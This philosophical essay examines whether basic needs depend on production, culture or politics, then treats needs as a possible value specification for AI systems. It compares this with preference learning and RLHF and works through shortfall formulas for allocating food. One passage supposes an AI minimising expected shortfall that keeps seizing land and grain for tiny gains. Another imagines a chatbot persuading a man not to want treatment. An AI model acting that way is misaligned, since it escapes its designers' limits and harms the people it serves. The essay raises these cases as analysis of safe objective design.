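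Medical research is a harder case for the idea that need requires an available treatment. The idea seems to imply that, before 1922, the needs of diabetics gave nobody a reason to look for insulin. Culyer could reply that better health is the end and that research was a means to it. He prefers to say that policymakers desire ends and that people need the means, though he allows that we can also talk about needing better health. Everyone agrees that dying children were a reason to look for a treatment, so the disagreement is then partly about whether to call that reason a need.

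A diabetic child in 1900 needed insulin as much as anyone whose body makes it, if "insulin" means the hormone and not the drug. Anything that had the same effect would have saved her, so she did not need an injection in particular.

A diabetic needs insulin even if she does not know it. Boltvinik uses this example against the young Heller, who had defined a need as a conscious desire. Investigators could also find the need before there was a product to meet it. In 1889, Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog developed diabetes, which suggested that the pancreas supplied something the body could not do without. Their evidence did not come from sales or output. The need was therefore independent of production by definition, and people could discover it largely without reference to production.

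Insulin did change other needs. From the 1930s, doctors saw more and more diabetics with damaged kidneys and eyes, because patients now lived long enough to develop the damage. A 50-year-old diabetic who needs dialysis needs it partly because factory-made insulin has kept her alive for 40 years. Her need is real, but it would not exist without earlier production, and nobody thinks she would have been better off without the insulin.

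### A household without a car

A hypothetical village of 400 households has one food shop, which must keep at least 250 of them as customers to stay open. A supermarket opens twelve kilometres away, and people begin to buy cars and shop there. When the 151st household switches, the village shop closes. Those 151 households bought cars for convenience, but the other 249 now have no food shop within walking distance. Buses can also run less often as they lose passengers, and local jobs can disappear if employers move to places where most of their staff can drive.

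The 249 households want the same things as before, and may dislike cars as much as they ever did, but going without a car has become much worse for them. This can happen without anyone seeing an advertisement or envying a neighbour, so it differs from the process Galbraith described, and it fits the stronger argument much better. It also shows that other people's purchases can create a need in people who bought nothing.

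Whether one of these households needs a car depends on what else is available. If a bus still runs or the supermarket delivers, it may not need one. Wiggins would say that it doesn't need one even if a bus route is only feasible. If there is no bus or delivery, and the nearest work and hospital are in the next town, the household needs a car to avoid serious harm, because without one it may lose its income, miss medical treatment and struggle to get enough to eat.

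The car is still only a satisfier, and the supermarket did not create the need for food. But an official who recognised only the need for food, and ignored how the household would get it, would leave the household hungry. So even if the basic need is constant, production can change nearly everything a person must have to meet it.

### Evidence on infrastructure

Economists have measured parts of this process. Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through the centre of an American city reduced the central city's population by about 18 per cent. He used highways in the government's original plan to avoid counting roads that planners built because people were already moving out. This is good evidence that roads changed where people lived, but it does not show that anyone came to harm without a car.

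Research on minimum incomes in Britain gets closer to measuring need by asking groups of ordinary people to agree on what a household must have for an acceptable standard of living. A 2010 study found that people in rural areas needed to spend 10 to 20 per cent more than people in towns, largely because they had to run a car. In 2012, groups of parents decided for the first time that families with children in towns also needed a car, because public transport was no longer good enough. These are opinions about need, and what most families own may have influenced them, but the parents' claim about public transport can be checked against bus timetables.

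In a 2014 study of low-income American families who had taken part in a housing experiment, Rolf Pendall and colleagues compared people with and without cars. Those with cars were about twice as likely to find a job and four times as likely to keep one. These figures probably exaggerate how much a car helps, because people with jobs can better afford cars and more organised people may be better at getting both. Still, it would be surprising if cars made no difference in cities where most jobs are hard to reach by bus.

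To tell whether a good has become a need, we can ask whether people who go without it now lose something they previously had without it, and whether the loss is serious. If so, the change in expectations followed a real change in what people need. This offers an answer to sceptics who think a need is only a desire that society has come to expect will be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes both internet access and television sets among the things that people used to regard as wants. When banks close their branches and governments put benefit forms online, someone without internet access can lose money that they could once have collected at a counter, whereas someone without a television mostly misses programmes.

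### Which kind of independence fails

In the village, needs are not causally independent of production, at least when they are as specific as the need for transport. Production can also change bodily needs. For example, heavy work increases the amount of food a person needs, and patients may need a different drug when bacteria become resistant to the one in use.

Evidential independence fails in part. To find out whether a household needs a car, we have to know whether the shop is open and the bus is running, and these are facts about what other people supply. We would learn much less from car sales, which could be just as high in a rich town with excellent buses, where people drive because they like it.

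Basic needs can still be defined without reference to production or demand. We can describe hunger or an untreated illness without mentioning shops, and we can say that a household needs whatever will prevent them. Job loss is harder to describe without such references, for the same reason that "worker" was difficult in Braybrooke's test, but the household's case doesn't rest on job loss alone.

A critic might still say that production affects which harms we count as serious. Losing most of one's teeth by 40 was common before modern dentistry, and people may have considered it an ordinary part of aging. Now it seems like a serious harm, perhaps only because dentists can prevent it. If that were the whole explanation, the threshold for serious harm would depend on what is produced, and so would the definition of basic needs.

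A toothless man in 1400 had as much trouble chewing as a toothless man has today, and his abscesses hurt as much, though people may have complained less because nothing could be done. A man without teeth may now also find it harder to get work or be ashamed to smile, because nearly everyone he meets has been to a dentist. Other people's dental care helps cause this additional harm, but the pain and the trouble with eating were serious before anyone could treat them.

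## Whether needs are relative to culture

A man with no teeth has trouble chewing in any century, whatever the people around him think of it. Other needs are harder to separate from people's ideas about how to live. A religious mother may say that her children need religious schooling, while her neighbour thinks they need nothing of the kind. People who conclude that needs are relative to culture may be making any of three claims:

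- People in different cultures claim to need different things.
- No description of needs is neutral between cultures.
- Political contest settles what people need.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. An anthropologist who records that two peoples say they need different things has not shown that their needs differ, because one or both could be mistaken.

None of the claims refers to production or demand, and a need could vary between cultures without depending on what anyone buys. But customs often follow what most people own, so if needs had to be defined by local custom, the definition could depend indirectly on what people buy.

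### What people claim to need

Boss observes in *Needs in Political Theory* that people in some culture will object to part of any proposed list of universal needs. The best argument from such disagreement is that if well-informed people have disagreed for generations about whether an item belongs on the list, perhaps no answer is correct.

Much of the disagreement is about satisfiers, as when one people eats rice and another eats bread. Some of it is about explanations. Gough recalls how he and Doyal answered the view that each culture has its own idea of health. They considered people from different cultures who had what biomedicine calls tuberculosis. One patient may blame bacteria and another a curse, but both lose weight and cough up blood, and the same drugs will cure them.

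Religious schooling is a harder case. Boss points out that theorists often defend a list of needs against objections by making its items more abstract. Miller treats the need for religious education as one local form of a need for education. Copp suggests that education may be a form of a more general need. The mother and her neighbour can then agree that children need education, but they still disagree about the school.

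People also disagree within cultures. A village elder may say that girls there need no schooling, and the girls may think otherwise. Gough reports Nussbaum's reply to relativists that real cultures change and borrow ideas from each other, and that their members argue among themselves. So a culture often has no single view of what its members need, and a theorist who defers to "the culture" may end up deferring to the elder. Boss notes that relativists can avoid this by specifying a fair way to find out what a society's norms are. But they then have to say what makes it fair, and they can't do that just by citing the norms.

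### Soper's dilemma

Lists of basic needs are full of words like "adequate" and "appropriate". To decide what counts as an adequate education, someone has to judge what an adult should be able to do, and people learn to make such judgements in a particular society. This is the best argument that no description of needs is neutral. Distinguishing needs from satisfiers does not answer it, because these words appear in the descriptions of the needs themselves.

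Soper posed this as a dilemma in her review of Doyal and Gough's book. A list of needs abstract enough for everyone to accept gives a government no guidance on what to provide, but one specific enough to give guidance risks presenting one culture's idea of the good as an objective need. "Everyone needs shelter" has the first problem, and a fixed amount of floor space per household has the second.

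Soper was not a relativist. She praised Doyal and Gough for facing the dilemma, and thought their project was more progressive than relativism, because people who do not care about the deprivation of others can use respect for cultural difference as an excuse.

Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, replied to her review. He granted that self-appointed authorities have often used the language of need to justify dominating people. But he argued that anyone who condemns them for it already relies on a shared idea of harm:

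1. Relativists say that nobody should impose one idea of need on every culture.
2. If this is a moral objection, they have to explain why pluralism is better than dictatorship.
3. The explanation must be that pluralism does less harm, or lets people flourish.
4. Unless "harm" and "flourish" mean something across cultures, the explanation is circular.

This works well against a relativist who says that colonial schooling harmed children. It also allows Doyal to object when people harm vulnerable members of their own society in the name of cultural purity. But a critic could reject the third step and say that people are entitled to run their own affairs, even badly. According to Gough, Nussbaum answers that respecting people's choices commits the critic to at least one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose for oneself. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how much schooling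 a person must have in order to choose. The argument also doesn't affect an anthropologist who says that every description of need is local and makes no moral objections.

Doyal's argument also doesn't answer Soper, who already preferred universal needs to relativism. It supports the claim that people share an abstract idea of harm, but Soper's dilemma is about getting from such an idea to a specific standard. Even if everyone agrees that conquest harms people, we still don't know whether a child needs six years of school or nine. When Soper objected that the list left out sexual relationships, Doyal replied, according to Boss, that more general items already covered them. This makes the list harder to reject but also less informative.

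A better answer is that the items on a list of needs can be rules. A dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight is the same rule for everybody, but it gives 600 mg to a 60 kg woman and 200 mg to a 20 kg child. A food requirement that varies with a person's body and work is the same kind of rule, and Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs have a similar purpose. Such rules work well for food and infections, where we can measure whether someone's health fails. We have no comparable measurement for schooling or floor space, so the dilemma is much more serious there.

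### Facts that make needs specific

Boss thinks that filling in a universal list of needs with local facts, which he calls "specifiers", undermines the reason for having one. A diabetic has the same general need for health care as anyone else, and her diabetes is the specifier that makes it a need for insulin. Theorists have also suggested climate, religion, heavy labour and racial oppression as specifiers.

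Many theorists give universal needs priority because nobody can escape being human. Boss replies that if a diabetic's need for insulin has the same priority, her diabetes must be just as inescapable, even though most people don't have it. And if theorists let culture specify what people need, as they do when they tell governments to respect local ways of meeting needs, then culture must be inescapable too. Culture could then create needs unrelated to the universal list, and the universal needs would no longer be special.

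This is a good objection to the view that basic needs must be the same for everyone. The working definition requires only that the same test apply to everyone, so one person can need something nobody else does.

Another of Boss's examples is harder to deal with. In one society, people think an adequate education includes a lot of art, and in another they care more about job skills. Suppose going without extra art lessons has the same consequences for a child in either society. If only the child in the first society needs the lessons, then need depends on custom rather than harm. Anyone who defines needs by harm has to say that both children need the lessons or neither does, and so must be willing to overrule one society's view of what is adequate, which many theorists have promised not to do.

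### Needs and political contest

Nancy Fraser argued in *Unruly Practices* (1989) that the important disputes begin after everyone has accepted the general need. Hardly anyone denies that homeless people need shelter from the cold, but people disagree about whether a homeless woman needs the police to leave her alone beside a warm-air vent, a bed in a hostel, or a permanent home. If she needs a home, there is a further dispute about whether she also needs rent subsidies, a job and childcare. Every answer burdens somebody, and officials, experts and campaigners have unequal power to get their answers accepted.

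Lawrence Hamilton, in *The Political Philosophy of Needs* (2003), argues that institutions and everyday practices shape both what people need and what they recognise as needs. Boss goes further, arguing that people create needs through repeated practices that always involve political struggle, and that needs rest on neither nature nor culture.

The best argument for this position is that each step from "shelter" to a particular flat involves a choice that benefits some people at the expense of others. No theorist has made these choices without controversy, and one who claims to have derived them from human nature may only have hidden the fact that they are political.

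But politics could settle which needs a state recognises without settling what people need. One of Fraser's own examples was violence against wives, which the authorities treated as a private matter until feminists campaigned against it and opened refuges. If political contest settled what people need, these women would not have needed protection until the campaigners won, and the campaigners would have been wrong to say that they did. Boss could reply that the women were being injured all along, and that their injuries only later became needs. But then we would want another word for what the women lacked before the campaign, and "need" already means that.

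Fraser thought some interpretations of a need are better than others, and that we could judge them by how fairly people had arrived at them and whether they put some groups at a disadvantage. Evidence about harm also narrows the choice. Someone who sleeps beside a vent risks frostbite and assault, so the vent is not enough. But this evidence doesn't determine how many rooms a flat should have, so people have to decide that politically.

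Boss himself shows the problems that arise if a society's norms alone determine what its members need. Suppose people in a rich country decide that everyone there needs a car, and people in a poor one decide that they need only food and blankets. If duties to meet needs cross borders, the poor may owe the rich some help with their cars. If the duties stop at borders, nobody abroad has to help in a famine. Outsiders also couldn't object to a norm under which women eat last, even if it exists only because men have always had the power to enforce it. Braybrooke, whose list rests on something like a consensus within a society, answers that any society's list will include food, and more than a "thimbleful of rice". That is surely true, but the reason is that people would starve on so little, whatever their society agreed on.

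### The linen shirt

Custom seems to create some needs. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith counted as necessaries both what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even the poorest, to go without. The Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, he supposed, but in most of Europe in his time a labourer would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". Custom also made leather shoes necessary for both sexes in England, for men but not women in Scotland, and for neither in France.

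Two centuries later, the sociologist Peter Townsend based his account of poverty on observations like this. In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he defined poor people as those whose resources are too small for the diet, activities and living conditions customary in their society. He surveyed about 2,000 households and scored them on twelve signs of deprivation, such as having no refrigerator, no cooked breakfast on most days and no week's holiday in the past year. Critics pointed out that some people skip a cooked breakfast because they don't like one.

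Amartya Sen objected to purely relative definitions of poverty in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). People who can buy only one Cadillac a day are not poor just because their neighbours can buy two. And if a famine makes everyone in a country hungry, poverty has increased even if nobody has fallen behind anyone else. Sen suggested that poverty is absolute in terms of what people are able to do, but often relative in terms of the goods they need to do it. The labourer in England and the one in ancient Rome both need to be able to appear in public without shame, but only the English labourer needs linen for this.

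Townsend replied in 1985 that Sen had underestimated how far society shapes even needs that look physical. How much food people need depends on the work their society gives them, and what they must buy depends on its customs. His earlier example was tea, which has almost no nutritional value but which people in some countries must be able to offer a visitor. Sen answered that by "absolute" he meant judging a person's deprivation by what she can't do, and not merely by comparing her with other people. He said an absolute standard in this sense could still change over time and differ between societies.

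Sen and Townsend disagreed less than they seemed to. Tea fits easily into Sen's scheme as something people in some countries need to receive friends. Townsend's stronger point is that societies may also differ in which abilities matter, so that receiving friends at home is important in one place and unusual in another. Sen could appeal to a more general ability, such as keeping up friendships, but he would then face Soper's dilemma, because a more general ability gives less guidance about what to provide.

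### Shame and what other people own

"Appearing in public without shame" does not name any commodity, so it looks like a need that we can define without reference to purchases. This would be doubtful if the shame were simply shame at owning less than other people, but Smith's explanation suggests that a labourer without a linen shirt was afraid people would think badly of his character. Smith said that people took the lack of a linen shirt as a sign of extreme poverty, and presumed that nobody became so poor without behaving very badly.

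Suppose a town has 100 labourers, and five of them spend their wages on drink and never own a linen shirt. While linen is expensive, 70 sober men have no linen shirt either. If an employer meets a man without one, the chance that he drinks is 5 in 75, or about 7 per cent. When linen becomes cheap, soon only five sober men are without it. The chance is now 5 in 10, and the employer starts turning away men without linen shirts. The five sober men have the same clothes as before, but they lose work because their neighbours bought linen shirts.

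The men's need for linen shirts therefore depends causally on what other people buy, and an investigator would have to find out who owns linen to discover the need. But the harm is that employers refuse to hire them, and we can describe that without mentioning linen. The men could also avoid this harm without linen shirts, for example by getting written references from people who know them.

Some shame comes only from comparison, as when a man is ashamed because his house is the smallest in the street. We could satisfy him only by making somebody else's house the smallest, so no amount of building could satisfy everyone. We can't state what he lacks without mentioning what his neighbours own, so if this counted as a basic need, the definition of basic needs would depend on what people buy.

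It seems reasonable not to count a man's shame about his house as serious harm. Shame is a poor guide to serious harm, since a rich man can be ashamed to carry his own shopping, while a woman who has always eaten last may feel no shame at all. If neighbours refuse to talk to a man or give him work because of his house, he suffers a serious loss of standing, which we can describe without comparing houses. We still have to judge how much loss of standing is serious. Being unable to get work clearly is, but missing a few invitations is a doubtful case, which people may judge by what is usual where they live.

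### What English speakers mean by "basic need"

Philosophers who define basic needs usually claim to stay fairly close to the ordinary concept. Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen tested this claim in three studies, reported in *Broad, subjective, relative*, with English speakers recruited online in the United States and Britain.

In study 1, the researchers recruited 166 people and analysed the answers of 149. For each of 13 features that theorists have linked to basic needs, participants imagined a person and an unspecified thing X that did not have the feature. For example, they imagined someone who completely lacks X but suffers no serious harm. They then rated how far they agreed that X could still be one of that person's basic needs. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score means that participants treated the feature as required.

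In study 2, 314 other people chose one statement from each pair of opposites. Half saw statements about what basic needs are like, and half saw statements about what they could or must be like. In study 3, 93 people explained in their own words what basic needs are, and two coders recorded the features each person mentioned. The table gives the results for the goals that basic needs might serve. For study 2, it uses the "must" version.

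| Goal | Study 1, mean score | Study 2, said needs must serve it | Study 3, mentioned it (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | −1.04 | 73% | 67 |
| Flourishing | +0.31 | 54% | 31 |
| Avoiding serious harm | −0.13 | 43% | 7 |
| Acting rationally | −0.61 | 42% | 1 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 | 37% | 2 |
| Functioning socially | −0.64 | 34% | 5 |

In study 1, participants did not treat survival or autonomy as required and were divided over serious harm. Yet survival came first in the other two studies. The wording may explain much of the difference. Someone who thinks basic needs nearly always concern survival can still agree that it "could" be appropriate to use the term for something else. The researchers also worried that participants had found it hard to reason about an abstract X, and designed study 2 to be simpler.

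Flourishing did better than serious harm in all three studies, but the support for it is weak. The 54 per cent in study 2 could easily be due to chance, and in a follow-up to study 1 with 153 people the mean for flourishing fell to −0.11. In study 3, 50 of the 67 people who mentioned survival also mentioned something else, so most of them did not think that needs were only about survival.

Participants rejected universality more consistently. The means in study 1 were about −1.4 and −1.5, and in study 2 only 12 per cent chose "Basic needs could not differ from one culture to the next". Even when the statement was that they do not in fact differ, only 33 per cent agreed. Confusion with satisfiers probably explains only some of this, because most people in study 1, when asked what they had imagined X to be, named things like food, water and shelter. But someone who believes that everyone needs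 food can also believe that needs could differ in other ways, so these answers are compatible with a common core of needs.

In study 2, only 11 to 17 per cent of participants chose the statements that needs must be independent of what people or cultures believe about them. Yet 90 per cent said that people could sometimes be mistaken about their own basic needs. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if believing that I need something were enough to make it true, I could never be wrong. The researchers suggest that participants accepted both ideas with qualifications, or that their beliefs are partly inconsistent.

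Eighty-one per cent of respondents said basic needs must be more than something we just want, which matters more for the comparison with demand. So the ordinary concept of need may be relative in some way, but most people do not treat needs as a kind of preference.

### Typical and marginal needs

Pölzler and Hannikainen (2022), in *The typicality effect in basic needs*, asked people to list at least ten things they associated with basic needs. All 95 people whose answers they analysed listed food, 84 listed water and 69 listed shelter. Fewer listed health (32), companionship (22), education (14), electricity (5) or a phone (3). People also tended to name the common items earlier. Nobody offered a general condition, such as "necessary to prevent harm".

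In further studies, participants rated some needs as better examples of basic needs than others and were quicker to classify the typical ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern with birds, where people think a sparrow is a better example than a penguin. Pölzler and Hannikainen suggest that people may recognise basic needs by their similarity to typical examples rather than by applying a rule. If so, philosophers may never find a short definition that fits every ordinary use of the term.

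The listing task by itself is weak evidence for this, since people asked for ten things will naturally give examples. It also measures what comes to mind more than what people think they need. Only 17 people listed air, but air came near the top when others rated how good an example each item was. A concept can also have both typical members and an exact definition. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, though both are divisible by two.

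### Departing from the ordinary concept

A theorist can reply that ordinary usage is only a starting point. Zoologists stopped calling whales fish, and theorists of need may similarly restrict "basic need" to what people must have to avoid serious harm. *Broad, subjective, relative* accepts that experts may remove inconsistencies from the concept, make its vague parts more precise and adapt it to their purposes.

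But they point out that theorists often recommend the concept because people already understand it and take it seriously. A government that wins an election by promising to meet basic needs, and then provides only what keeps people alive, can't claim that voters agreed to that. Experts who redefine the concept can also look paternalistic, and they may have their own biases. Academics tend to earn more than average, and an earlier study by two of the researchers found that people with higher incomes had narrower ideas of basic needs.

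These drawbacks mostly concern persuasion, and a theorist can reduce them by stating the definition openly and arguing for it. Someone who defines needs by serious harm may lose the automatic support of people who had flourishing in mind. But how voters use the word "need" does not affect whether a child will go blind without vitamin A.

Widening the concept to match ordinary usage would have drawbacks too. It is harder to say what a flourishing life requires than what prevents blindness, and meeting those requirements may be less urgent. The surveys also can't be used to determine how far the ordinary concept varies between cultures, because all the participants were native English speakers living in Britain or the United States. The researchers warn against assuming that the Indonesian or Japanese terms for "basic needs" work in the same way.

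## Needs as a specification for AI systems

A theorist who defines basic needs by serious harm can leave borderline cases open. People who build AI systems have less freedom to do this, because a system that allocates food or answers medical questions will act in those cases whether or not anyone has thought about them. Its builders need a value specification, which states what the system should pursue or respect precisely enough to guide and test its behaviour. Most value specifications so far have used people's preferences. Needs are a possible alternative, and trying to write them as an objective shows how much the harm-based definition leaves undecided.

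### How preferences became the usual target

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Nobody can write out everything people value, so researchers have mostly tried to make systems learn it from what people do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to the economists' idea of revealed preference. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, a single utility number for each outcome can represent them. Doing what the person wants then becomes maximizing a number, which computers do well.

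AI developers can use choices, clicks or ratings as evidence of what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers from someone's behaviour, such as how they drive, which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. Designers of recommendation systems often assume that the item a user is most likely to click on is the one they find most rewarding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

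People don't always choose what they prefer, so researchers usually assume that they only tend to. For two options a and b with utilities U(a) and U(b), the standard model gives the chance of choosing a as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(a) − U(b)]))

where β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. At zero, she chooses at random. Imagine that the woman who has always eaten last gives the second helping to her son on 73 evenings out of 100. If β is 1, the utility of giving it away exceeds the utility of eating it by about 1. If β is 2, the difference is only half as large. If β is −1, the same 73 evenings mean that she would rather eat the food herself and reliably acts against her own preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out perverse readings like this one. Her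 choices alone can't tell a system which reading is right, and none of the readings mentions her anaemia.

Unlike buyers, raters don't pay for the answer they prefer, so a rich rater has no more influence than a poor one. But only the people developers recruit have any influence, and they have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students.

### The case against treating preferences as basic

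In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) pointed out that a system could follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but that was not what he wanted. Gabriel also argued that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can choose wrongly. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from, and whether to exclude some people, such as sociopaths.

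Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that sometimes the reasons don't produce a ranking. A woman may be unable to say whether she would rather keep her job or move to be near her sister. If the two options were exactly tied, even a tiny pay rise would settle the matter, but it doesn't. A single utility number for each option can represent a preference or a tie, but not her inability to rank them. Preferences also change over time and between settings, which makes it unclear which ones a system should satisfy.

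They propose that a system should follow norms suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They do not propose needs, and someone could accept all their arguments against preferences and still think needs are the wrong replacement.

More recent work suggests that people want different things from AI systems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, including cited sources, expert opinion and unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. A rater who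 can only pick one of two answers cannot express that distinction or give a reason.

Everyone answered in English, and the answers averaged about 40 words, so they show what came to mind rather than what people would think after reflection. Two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The survey also asked about a model's behaviour, not about what people must have. Still, the finding about truthfulness suggests that a list of needs may not escape such disagreement, since "adequate housing" can have as many meanings as "truthful".

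Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values give no unique, fixed target because they differ between people and change over time, and because AI systems may change the values by which people later judge those systems. He considers a 2025 proposal by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align systems with principles produced by a fair process, and replies that this only moves the problem to deciding which processes are fair.

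AI systems seem less able to change their target when that target is what people need rather than what they want. A chatbot could persuade the man with the infected leg not to want treatment, but the infection would still destroy his leg. A technology can still change what people need by changing their surroundings, as cars did in the village that lost its shop.

### Needs in the developers' own documents

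The companies that build chatbots publish documents about how they intend them to behave, and these mention needs. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to find the response that addresses "the needs of those it is helping". It then lists the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for an answer, autonomy and wellbeing as things to pay attention to. The first three are kinds of wants. If a user wants a program to run, his need to have a bug fixed is instrumental to that want.

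On wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to do much more than satisfy users' wishes. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and avoid encouraging reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection. But flourishing is a much higher standard than avoiding serious harm, and what a person would endorse on reflection is still a hypothetical preference.

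OpenAI also uses the word loosely. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's goal is to create models "aligned with the needs of users and developers", where the developers are mostly firms building products on its models. A firm's needs from a model are nearly always instrumental. *Our approach to the Model Spec* groups "user preferences and needs" together as things the company learns about over time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closest to the idea of a basic need in its "red-line principles", which describe human safety and human rights as paramount to the company's mission. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should relate to teenagers, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list a later update that added guidance on human agency and oversight.

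Both companies look beyond what users ask for. But "needs" in these passages mostly means whatever would help a particular user or customer, with no threshold below which someone counts as in need.

### Needs-aware AI

In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) complain that AI researchers often promise to serve human needs without defining them, and assume that people can easily tell their needs from their wants and put them into words. They call for "needs-aware" systems, whose designers measure needs, use them as an input and check the results against them. Such systems range from those that prioritise needs above everything else to those that only take some account of them. Human and Watkins also separate needs from satisfiers, so that a system could detect a shortage of nutrients and then look for a local food that supplies them.

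They think AI might help to discover needs too, for example by finding patterns in which goods leave people better nourished. One tool they mention is Judea Pearl's "probability of necessity". Among people who took a drug and recovered, this is the share who would not have recovered without it. In a randomised trial where 90 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 30 per cent without it, and the drug never prevents a recovery, the probability is

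(0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9

or about two-thirds. This is a useful way to measure how far people depend on a satisfier. It can't establish that the illness was a serious harm, and the same formula would apply to a shampoo and shiny hair.

Human and Watkins list seven definitions of need from different disciplines, including "gaps in results" and things without which a person will be seriously harmed, without choosing between them. They think a single definition is probably neither possible nor desirable, and that a health system and a court might use different ones. They also acknowledge that they have not settled which needs come first, how to measure whether someone has met a need, or how to balance a person's needs against those of an organisation or a society.

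Allowing several definitions is reasonable, since what a state owes its citizens may also differ from what it owes foreigners. Counting organisations as having needs is riskier. A company can be said to need higher sales, and a system that weighed this against a customer's need for sleep would be treating demand as a need. The paper is a call for research, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not being a specification, but someone else still has to write one.

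### A shortfall objective

The simplest version adds up how far people fall below each threshold:

Total shortfall = Σ wₖ × max(0, tₚₖ − xₚₖ) / tₚₖ

Here xₚₖ is how much person p has of whatever meets need k, tₚₖ is that person's threshold, and wₖ is the weight of the need. The sum runs over every person and every need, and the system's task is to make it as small as possible. Dividing by the threshold turns each shortfall into a fraction, so we can add shortfalls in food to shortfalls in water. A woman with 1,500 of the 2,000 kilocalories she needs has a food shortfall of 0.25. If she also has 10 of the 15 litres of water she needs, her water shortfall is about 0.33, and with both weights set to 1 she adds 0.58 to the total. Because of the "max", having more than the threshold does not reduce the total.

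If an AI system's objective is to reduce unmet needs, the best possible total is zero, so the objective has a limit. An objective that rewards every satisfied preference lacks this limit, since people can nearly always want one more thing. Gabriel notes that aiming for enough instead of as much as possible might partly solve the safety problems that come with very powerful optimisers.

The ceiling helps less when the future is uncertain. Suppose everyone has enough to eat, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of a bad harvest that would leave 1,000 people with a shortfall of 0.5 each. The expected total shortfall is 5. A second grain store might reduce the chance of that shortfall to 1 in 10,000 and the expected total to 0.05, and a third would reduce it further. A system that minimised the expected total could go on taking land and grain forever in return for tiny gains. The designers would have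 to make it weigh the resources it uses against the gains, or set an acceptable level of risk.

The shortfall objective also ignores purchasing power. If a diner will pay 40 for a fifth course and a hungry woman can pay 2 for bread, a system that maximised what people would pay would choose the fifth course over the bread. The shortfall objective gives that course no value. Prices still affect what the system can afford to provide, but they don't affect whose shortfall counts.

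Several things remain to be chosen, and the formula has a symbol for each without helping to fill it in:

- The list of needs decides whether k includes company and schooling as well as food.
- Thresholds have to come from a standard, and protein already offers two, one for the average person and one that is enough for nearly everyone.
- A measure of food could be what an agency delivers, what people eat or what blood tests show.
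- Weights fix the exchange rate between needs. If schooling has a tenth of the weight of food, ten children with no schooling at all count the same as one person with no food at all.

Physiology can narrow down some of the thresholds and measures, but it has nothing to offer on the weights.

### Dividing 600 kilocalories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show that "distribute according to need" has no single meaning. Two people each need 2,000 kilocalories a day. One is short by 1,000 and the other by 500, and only 600 more are available. Dividing the 600 in proportion to the shortfalls gives the first person 400 and the second 200, which leaves the first still short by twice as much as the second. Giving them 550 and 50 leaves each short by 450.

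| Division of the food | Shortfalls left | Total | Sum of squares | People still short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 (proportional) | 600 and 300 | 900 | 450,000 | 2 |
| 550 and 50 (equalising) | 450 and 450 | 900 | 405,000 | 2 |
| 600 and 0 (all to the hungrier person) | 400 and 500 | 900 | 410,000 | 2 |
| 100 and 500 (fill the smaller gap first) | 900 and 0 | 900 | 810,000 | 1 |

The total is 900 in every row, so all these divisions score the same on the shortfall objective. If we square each shortfall before adding, large ones count for more and equalising them is best. If we count the people who are still short, it is best to feed the second person fully and leave the first with almost nothing. In 1984, the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of poverty measures that differ in this way, by the power to which they raise each person's shortfall,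 and someone has to choose that power.

The rules lead to more sharply different allocations if people benefit unequally from the same food. Suppose the first person has a bowel disease, so that every 100 kilocalories she eats reduce her shortfall by only 50. Minimising the total shortfall means filling the second person's gap first, which leaves her shortfall at 950 and his at 0. Bringing the two shortfalls as close together as possible by handing out food means giving her all 600, which leaves 700 and 500. Minimising the sum of squares gives her 480 and leaves 760 and 380. A rule requiring strict equality would also mean taking food away from the second person until his shortfall matched hers, which would help nobody.

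Roger Crisp proposes a compromise that gives extra weight to people with greater needs, but enough small needs can still outweigh a large one. If we count untreated kidney failure as a shortfall of 1 and a minor headache as 0.01, then even if we square the shortfalls to give larger ones more weight, 10,001 headaches outweigh one case of kidney failure. Crisp therefore excludes trivial needs until the others have been met, and admits that everything depends on where one draws that line. Defining needs by serious harm would exclude the headaches, but enough broken wrists would still outweigh the kidney failure. Nicole Hassoun's compromise would also give credit for the number of people helped, which makes this problem worse.

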